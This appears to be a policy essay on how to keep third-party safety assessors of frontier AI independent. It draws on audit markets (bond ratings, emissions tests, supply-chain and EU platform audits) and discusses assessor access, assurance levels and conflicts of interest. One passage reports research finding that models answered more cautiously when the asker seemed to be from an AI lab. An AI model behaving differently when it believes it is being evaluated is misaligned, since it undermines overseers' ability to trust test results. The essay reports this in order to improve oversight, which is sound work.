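Payment alone made no detectable difference, but choice did in the first study, which had 100 auditors. In the second study, the overall gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but a clear difference remained when the evidence suggested that a firm was more likely bad than good. In those cases, auditors in the version with choice still called the firm good 42% of the time, compared with about 20% in the other two versions, according to Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix.

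In the first study, auditors in the version where firms chose their auditors put the chance that the firm was good at 63% on average, the same as those whom the experimenters paid, so they were not deceiving themselves. They seem to have been returning a favour, because the leniency was concentrated among auditors who had been a firm's first choice or who said they felt obliged to the firm. Firms also rewarded leniency. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time were picked in 65% of cases by the firm that chose first, compared with 34–42% for stricter auditors.

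The players were mostly students of about 20, and the experimenters gave the firms extra tokens to cover the fee, so paying an auditor took one click and cost the firm nothing it had earned. Auditors may feel more obliged to a real client that spends its own money. Nobody tested a firm that chooses an auditor whom someone else pays, so choice might do harm only when combined with payment. Because the auditors got their evidence without effort, the game can't show whether assigned auditors would work less hard.

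In Italy, town councils used to appoint the auditors of their own accounts. From 2012, the government drew auditors by lot as old contracts expired, but the towns still paid them. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022), the economist Silvia Vannutelli compares towns that switched at different times and finds that random assignment raised their budget surpluses by about 9% and their debt repayments by about 8%. These figures measure how well the towns managed their money, so they are only indirect evidence of how strict the auditors were. The reform also brought in auditors from farther away, so some of the effect may come from weaker local ties.

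### When bond issuers began to pay

Bond ratings offer a longer record, but an issuer that pays a rating agency usually hires it as well. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P switched in 1974, four years after Moody's, according to an earlier summary by Jiang and colleagues. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

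S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had most reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower quality. Comparing two ratings of the same bond also rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the economy. This is good evidence that the switch made ratings more generous. It doesn't prove that they became less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the issuer's money from the effect of its new power to take its business elsewhere.

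Later research suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. *Do rating agencies benefit from providing higher ratings?* shows that agencies have reason to fear losing business over low ratings. When Moody's and Fitch moved their ratings of American municipal bonds to a different scale, many clients' ratings improved, and both agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share.

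Competition had opposite effects depending on who paid the new competitor. Han Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014) looks at companies that Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to rate. S&P's ratings of those companies then followed their credit risk more closely, although the issuers were still paying S&P. Investors could now check S&P's ratings against an independent one. However, Egan-Jones may have picked companies that investors were starting to watch more closely anyway.

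Fitch, by contrast, charged issuers. Its share of American corporate ratings grew from about one in ten in 1997 to about one in three in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, finds that where Fitch gained ground, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), by Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues, finds that this relationship disappears after allowing for lasting differences between industries, which could have affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings. The evidence from bonds that a client-paid competitor lowers standards is therefore weaker than it first appears.

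Agencies can also inflate a rating when the issuer hasn't dropped them for a more generous competitor. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from pools of other debts. Top-rated slices with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a rating from just one. If issuers had mainly shopped for ratings, the slices with one rating should have defaulted more often, because the missing agency might have been less generous. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported.

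That is evidence of catering. It may partly reflect the CDO market, where investors paid more for securities with two ratings. An issuer that wanted both ratings had little to gain from dropping the stricter agency, but could still press it to match the other. Shopping could be more common where one favourable report is enough, as it would be under most AI audit laws.

Closeness to the business seems to matter even within one agency. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 paper by Griffin and Tang, which compared two teams at the same rating agency. The surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-minded ratings team, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. Issuers paid for both teams' work. An AI assessor could similarly separate the staff who negotiate contracts from those who write the findings.

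The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends client payment, arguing that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. As evidence, it notes that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs of the financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

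This shows that the agencies could rank securities, which helps an investor choose between two. But if an agency makes every rating three grades too high, the ranking is still correct even though the top grade no longer means that a security is safe. A buyer of an AI system who relies on a certificate needs to know whether the system is safe enough, not just whether it is safer than one that failed.

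### Cars and clothing factories

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations. Motorists chose and paid the station in every case, and only the level of competition differed. Stations with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

Stations aren't located at random, and those in crowded areas may test cleaner cars, so some of the gap in pass rates could reflect real differences in emissions. It is harder to explain by cleaner cars why stations lose customers whose cars they fail. Bennett and colleagues note that some American states run their own testing facilities, though most use private firms.

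Bennett and colleagues also argue that competition is especially likely to encourage leniency when rules restrict price competition, because a station that can't offer a lower price can still offer an easier pass. Gujarat combined its flat fee with random assignment, so firms didn't choose their auditors. A law that fixed AI assessors' fees but let developers choose their assessor could make leniency worse.

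The evidence that seems to point most directly to payment comes from factories that supply global brands. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. In a later account of the research, Hugill and colleagues specify that the comparison was with audits the buyer paid for.

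Nobody assigned the payer at random. A well-run factory may be more willing to pay for an audit because it expects a good report to attract customers. A factory that pays may also have more say over who audits it and when. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Toffel, 2017) notes that firms subject to monitoring typically both select and pay their monitors, which makes the effects of paying and choosing hard to separate in ordinary records.

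The audit results also depended heavily on the individual auditor. Teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, when all their members were men, and when one of them had visited the factory before. Short and Toffel's review of research on third-party monitors also finds more leniency when monitors have a long relationship with the client, could sell it other services, or face more competition. Several of these problems would remain even if the payment system were reformed.

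Independence from the factory doesn't guarantee good work either. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) used records from a global clothing brand that employed its own auditors and also hired outside firms. The brand's own auditors did better, recording more violations. The brand could supervise them closely, whereas an outside firm can save money by doing less. The outside firms improved when the brand used its own auditors alongside them or rotated the work. An AI fund that hired assessors without supervising them could expect the same problem.

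### Sorting the findings

| What varied | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Laboratory game | No extra leniency when the firm paid |
| Payer, and possibly chooser | Supply chain audits | Fewer violations when the factory paid |
| Payer and chooser | S&P from 1974 | Ratings rose to match Moody's |
| Chooser | Laboratory game | More good reports for bad firms |
| Chooser | Italian towns | Larger surpluses, faster debt repayment |
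| Competition for clients | Vehicle testing | More passes |
| Competition for clients | Fitch's growth | Higher and less accurate ratings, but disputed |
| Checking, by an investor-paid competitor | Egan-Jones and S&P | S&P's ratings became more accurate |
| Payer, chooser, fee, checking and bonus | Gujarat | About 80% fewer false passes |

The evidence suggests that letting clients choose their assessor does more harm than having them pay. In every setting outside the laboratory where assessors paid by the client were more lenient, the client also chose the assessor or may have done so. In Italy and in the laboratory, results improved when the only change was that someone else chose the assessor, even though the client still paid. The vehicle tests fit this too, since a motorist's threat to go elsewhere is more credible when there is another station nearby.

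The evidence that payment alone is harmless is much weaker. It comes from a game with small stakes and from Italian towns that nobody compared with towns whose auditors were paid by someone else. A legislature can reasonably let developers pay assigned assessors, since the alternative is to find tens of millions of dollars elsewhere, but it should measure the effect. For example, the state could pay for a random fifth of the audits and check whether those are stricter.

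One argument for client choice is that at least a few clients value honest audits. In separate work on Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge factories more. But 29% of readings in that market were false passes, so demand for accuracy was evidently too weak to keep the whole market honest.

### Tests without a known answer

These findings are hard to apply to AI because most of the studies could check assessments against something close to a true answer. In Gujarat, a back-checker could sample the same pipe ten days after the auditor, and bonds eventually default or don't. There is no similar way to check whether a model would deceive its users next year.

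Of the measures in the Gujarat package, accuracy bonuses transfer worst to AI evaluation. When there is no known answer, the bonus rewards agreement with the back-checker. If both use the same flawed method, both look accurate even if they missed a danger. An assessor that used a new method to find a real problem that the back-checker missed would look inaccurate and lose money.

Back-checks would also take too long to expose a modest bias. Auditors under Gujarat's old rules understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Suppose an AI assessor understates risk by the same amount, and that chance makes two honest assessments of the same model differ by a standard deviation of one. After *n* back-checks, the average gap stands out from chance at the usual 5% level if

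0.30 > 1.645 ÷ √*n*

This requires about 30 back-checks, and even then the bias would show up only half the time. In the earlier example of a fund with six assessors, each assessor had a back-check every two and a half years, so 30 would take 75 years. Each assessment contains many separate scores, which would speed this up, but errors within an assessment tend to be correlated, which limits the gain.

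Back-checks would still catch cruder faults, even without agreement on how dangerous the model is. Many of Gujarat's false readings were probably made up, and a second team can check whether an AI assessor ran the tests it reported. The team can repeat them on the same version of the model with the same settings and compare the scores. It can also read the transcripts to see whether the assessor overlooked obvious warning signs.

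Regulators could borrow another method from Gujarat, where a cluster of readings just under the limit exposed the auditors' false reporting. Many developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If assessors' scores often fell just below those thresholds, a regulator would have reason to look more closely. However, the regulator would need many comparable scores to detect this pattern, and developers could produce it honestly by stopping training just short of a threshold.

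Random assignment transfers best to AI assessment, because an administrator can assign assessors by lot without knowing the right answer. The auditors in the laboratory also had to judge from uncertain evidence, and letting clients choose their auditors did the most harm when that evidence was unfavourable. AI assessors will often face such cases.

Honest reports also need to carry consequences. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were the ones likely to have their electricity cut off, while plants slightly over the limit carried on much as before. A developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable assessment may also carry on as before, however truthful the assessor. Gujarat's back-checkers could also visit factories unannounced and take their own samples, an advantage that AI assessors mostly lack.

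## Can an assessor be independent when the developer controls access?

An assessor paid from a common fund and assigned by lot still can't test a frontier model properly unless the developer cooperates. The developer may decide which version of the model the assessor gets, for how long, and with which documents. An honest assessor can miss a danger if it sees too little, so this control can soften a result even when the developer doesn't pay the assessor.

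The threat of losing access also belongs in the earlier inequality, where an assessor gains from leniency if *p* × *V* > *q* × *C*. It means that *V* can be above zero even for an assessor that takes no money from developers. Suppose a non-profit raises $8 million a year to test four developers' models. If one developer shuts it out, it can no longer do a quarter of the work its donors are paying for, so *V* is roughly $2 million a year. METR takes no payment from developers, yet it has admitted that wanting to stay on good terms with them affected how it worked. Changing the payer is worth doing because it would remove the fear of losing fees, but assessors could still fear losing access.

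### What an assessor needs to see

Developers keep many versions of a model, and the public one may not be the riskiest. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can approve a well-controlled public product without ever seeing a more dangerous internal system. Versions from earlier in training also matter, because a fault can appear partway through and later become hard to detect. If a developer gives the assessor only the finished product, the report can be accurate but omit the main danger.

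Assessors also need versions of the model with the safeguards removed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards can hide how capable a model is. When the public version refuses to help design a weapon, for example, the assessor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse.

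Without internal records, an assessor can't tell whether the developer ran the safety tests it describes, or whether it reported only the best of several runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained a model.

The effect of limited computing is easier to measure. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 500 attempts on average. An assessor with enough computing credits for 1,500 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but with 100 attempts the chance is only 18%. An assessor that makes *N* attempts and sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly

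3 ÷ *N*

An assessor that finds nothing in 100 attempts can truthfully say so, but the behavior it was testing for could still occur in as many as 3% of attempts. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits in the Hugging Face inquiry, more than many non-profits could afford. A developer that supplies the credits therefore influences how many attempts the assessor can make.

Giving assessors too little time before release has similar effects. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Assessors need time to design tests for each model and fix the ones that don't work, and some software faults show up only after hours of running.

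A developer that can stop publication can keep findings from the public without influencing them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. She also calls working alongside the company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", so deep access can itself weaken independence.

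Even full access may not reveal how a model treats ordinary users. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to be from an AI lab. Assessors therefore also need a way to test a model without revealing who they are.

### What deeper access makes possible

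Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much a reader still has to take on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; several versions of one system, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
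| AAL-2 | Months; some view of the model's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models' internals, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
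| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised hardware | Several million a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. The first report relies far more on the developer's word, though customers might find the two equally reassuring.

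Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The $5 million audit in the earlier examples should be enough for AAL-2, so at that level money is probably less of an obstacle than access.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to limit access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It says assessors should show that they can keep secrets before they receive any. It adds that repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and that some tests may be impossible to repeat without exposing company secrets.

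Charnock and colleagues agree that giving assessors access carries risks. Outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An assessor that works for several developers might carry one company's know-how to another, and a dishonest one could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. They think known precautions can probably deal with these risks. For example, assessors could read documents on the company's premises or use accounts that expire automatically.

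It is sensible to give assessors only the access they need, but someone has to decide what they need. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing when to bring assessors in and how deep their assessments go. It accepts that a model version with limited safety training could help some assessments, but doesn't propose letting anyone overrule a developer that refuses to supply one.

Readers often can't tell how much access an assessor had. Of the 20 evaluation reports covered in *Audit Cards*, some by developers themselves, only seven stated what resources the evaluators had, such as model access, computing or time. Only three gave details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and none explained when its results would go out of date. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so practice may have changed. Evaluators had little reason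 under the rules to disclose more, since only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the same study called for details of access and resources.

### Bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an annual independent audit of the automated tools they use to hire or promote people. In earlier voluntary audits, clients could keep considerable control. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the hiring-software company HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and how the public heard about the results, and its competitor Pymetrics helped decide the questions for its audit.

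Few employers have published an audit under the law. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software falls under it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes AI.

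The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not disability or age, and it sets no pass mark. Auditors compare how often a tool selects members of each group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so the audits often reported results unfavorable to employers.

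Missing data make even the good ratios unreliable. Suppose 50 more people applied in this example without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's ratio would fall to 0.6, but if it selected them all, the ratio would rise to nearly 1.3. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. On the most pessimistic assumption about these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants.

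The auditors could work only with the data they had. In 16% of the audit reports, they used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the applicants' scores were random numbers. Auditors could also pool records from several employers, so one company's audit might contain little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed. When an employer publishes an audit based on test or pooled data, job applicants may learn almost nothing about that employer, even if the audit is honest.

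### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much better access. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), each must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform has to give its auditor "all relevant data", and the fee can't depend on the result. But the platform chooses the auditor and, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), is also responsible for ensuring that the auditor is independent.

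The auditors did criticise their clients. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts negative conclusions in 18 of the first 19 audits, published in 2024, with Wikipedia the exception. In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published audits received negative opinions.

The auditors were much more lenient about one of the Digital Services Act's central duties, identifying and reducing risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. In the first round, only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on this duty, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Three of the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. Their industry coalition advised that auditors should often give no conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating.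 *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists fourteen provisions that EY left out of its Facebook audit.

EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work, so lack of access doesn't explain these gaps. EY's contract with Facebook's parent company, Meta, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY used the text of the act and Meta's own definitions as its standard. Campaigners had complained that personalised recommendations on Facebook did not stay off after users turned them off. Anyone with a phone could have checked this, but EY did not raise it as a problem. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms.

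*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as interviews and document checks. The paper recommends also simulating users and watching what the algorithm does. In one study it cites, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who relied on the platform's own explanations would have missed the error. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and also found significant problems with how auditors verified platforms' transparency.

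X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the coalition's guidance and found that X had not properly assessed several risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and replaced it with BDO the next year. BDO followed the guidance and gave no conclusion on matters where the Commission was investigating X. Albert infers that X wanted a more deferential auditor. X may have had other reasons, but of the 19 platforms audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. This looks like certifier shopping, and the auditor's right to data did not prevent it.

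The platform audits therefore suggest that access alone is not enough to make an auditor independent while the client chooses the auditor. The evidence is limited because the duty to reduce risks to society is new and vague. Auditors may also have been cautious because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

### Too few assessors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21–50 staff and Apollo 15–20, while the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. The shortage is even worse if an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, as Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko.

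Because there are few developers, auditors also have few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. In other fields, the usual benchmark for a single client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from six developers and had no other clients would exceed both, with about 17% coming from each. If it audited only two developers, for $5 million each, it would need total fees of about $33 million to stay within 15%, including $23 million from other clients. Under a 10% cap, it would need $40 million from other clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

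A strict cap would favour large accounting firms, which already dominate the EU's platform audits. They could subcontract the technical work to specialists, but a small specialist might then depend on one accounting firm instead of one developer. A shortage of assessors can also protect them, as it may have done for Europe's device certifiers, because a busy firm can replace a lost client. An AI assessor with only six possible clients has less of this protection.

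Conflict-of-interest rules can shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Suppose 100 people can do audits, and three of them arrive from each of six developers every year. A two-year ban on auditing a former employer would exclude six of them from any one audit, while a two-year ban on auditing any developer would exclude 36. If 40% of the remaining 64 owned shares in some developer and the rules excluded them too, only 38 would be left. If five of the original 100 were experts in a particular specialism, about two of them would be left on average, and sometimes none.

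The narrower ban is more practical, though a former employee who still owns shares in one developer could gain from a harsh report on its rival. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could still work as a subcontractor on a specific technical question. Banning assessors from taking jobs with a developer after an audit would be harder to sustain, because developers pay more and the ban would deter some people from becoming assessors.

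### Making access a right

A law can give assessors access before more assessors have been trained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Illinois promises auditors what they reasonably need. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access that could make such phrases more precise. For a minor update, assessors might only need to send the model requests and read its answers. For a large jump in capability, they would get a partial view of the model's internals. For a step change, they would get full access and could retrain the model to see what it can do.

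Publicly provided computing would make assessors less dependent on gifts, but they would still need the developer's permission to run a closed model. Developers might give that permission more readily if the public computers were encrypted, like the machine on which AVERI tested a small Google model. However, the method would have to work for much larger models.

A developer can still dispute what counts as relevant or reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediators who would settle such disputes quickly. They also think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Withholding evidence would then count against a developer, so it would have less to gain from hiding a problem. FTI did something similar when X said it had carried out a risk assessment but failed to produce it. X was then free to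 hire another auditor, so such a rule would work much better if developers couldn't replace their assessors.
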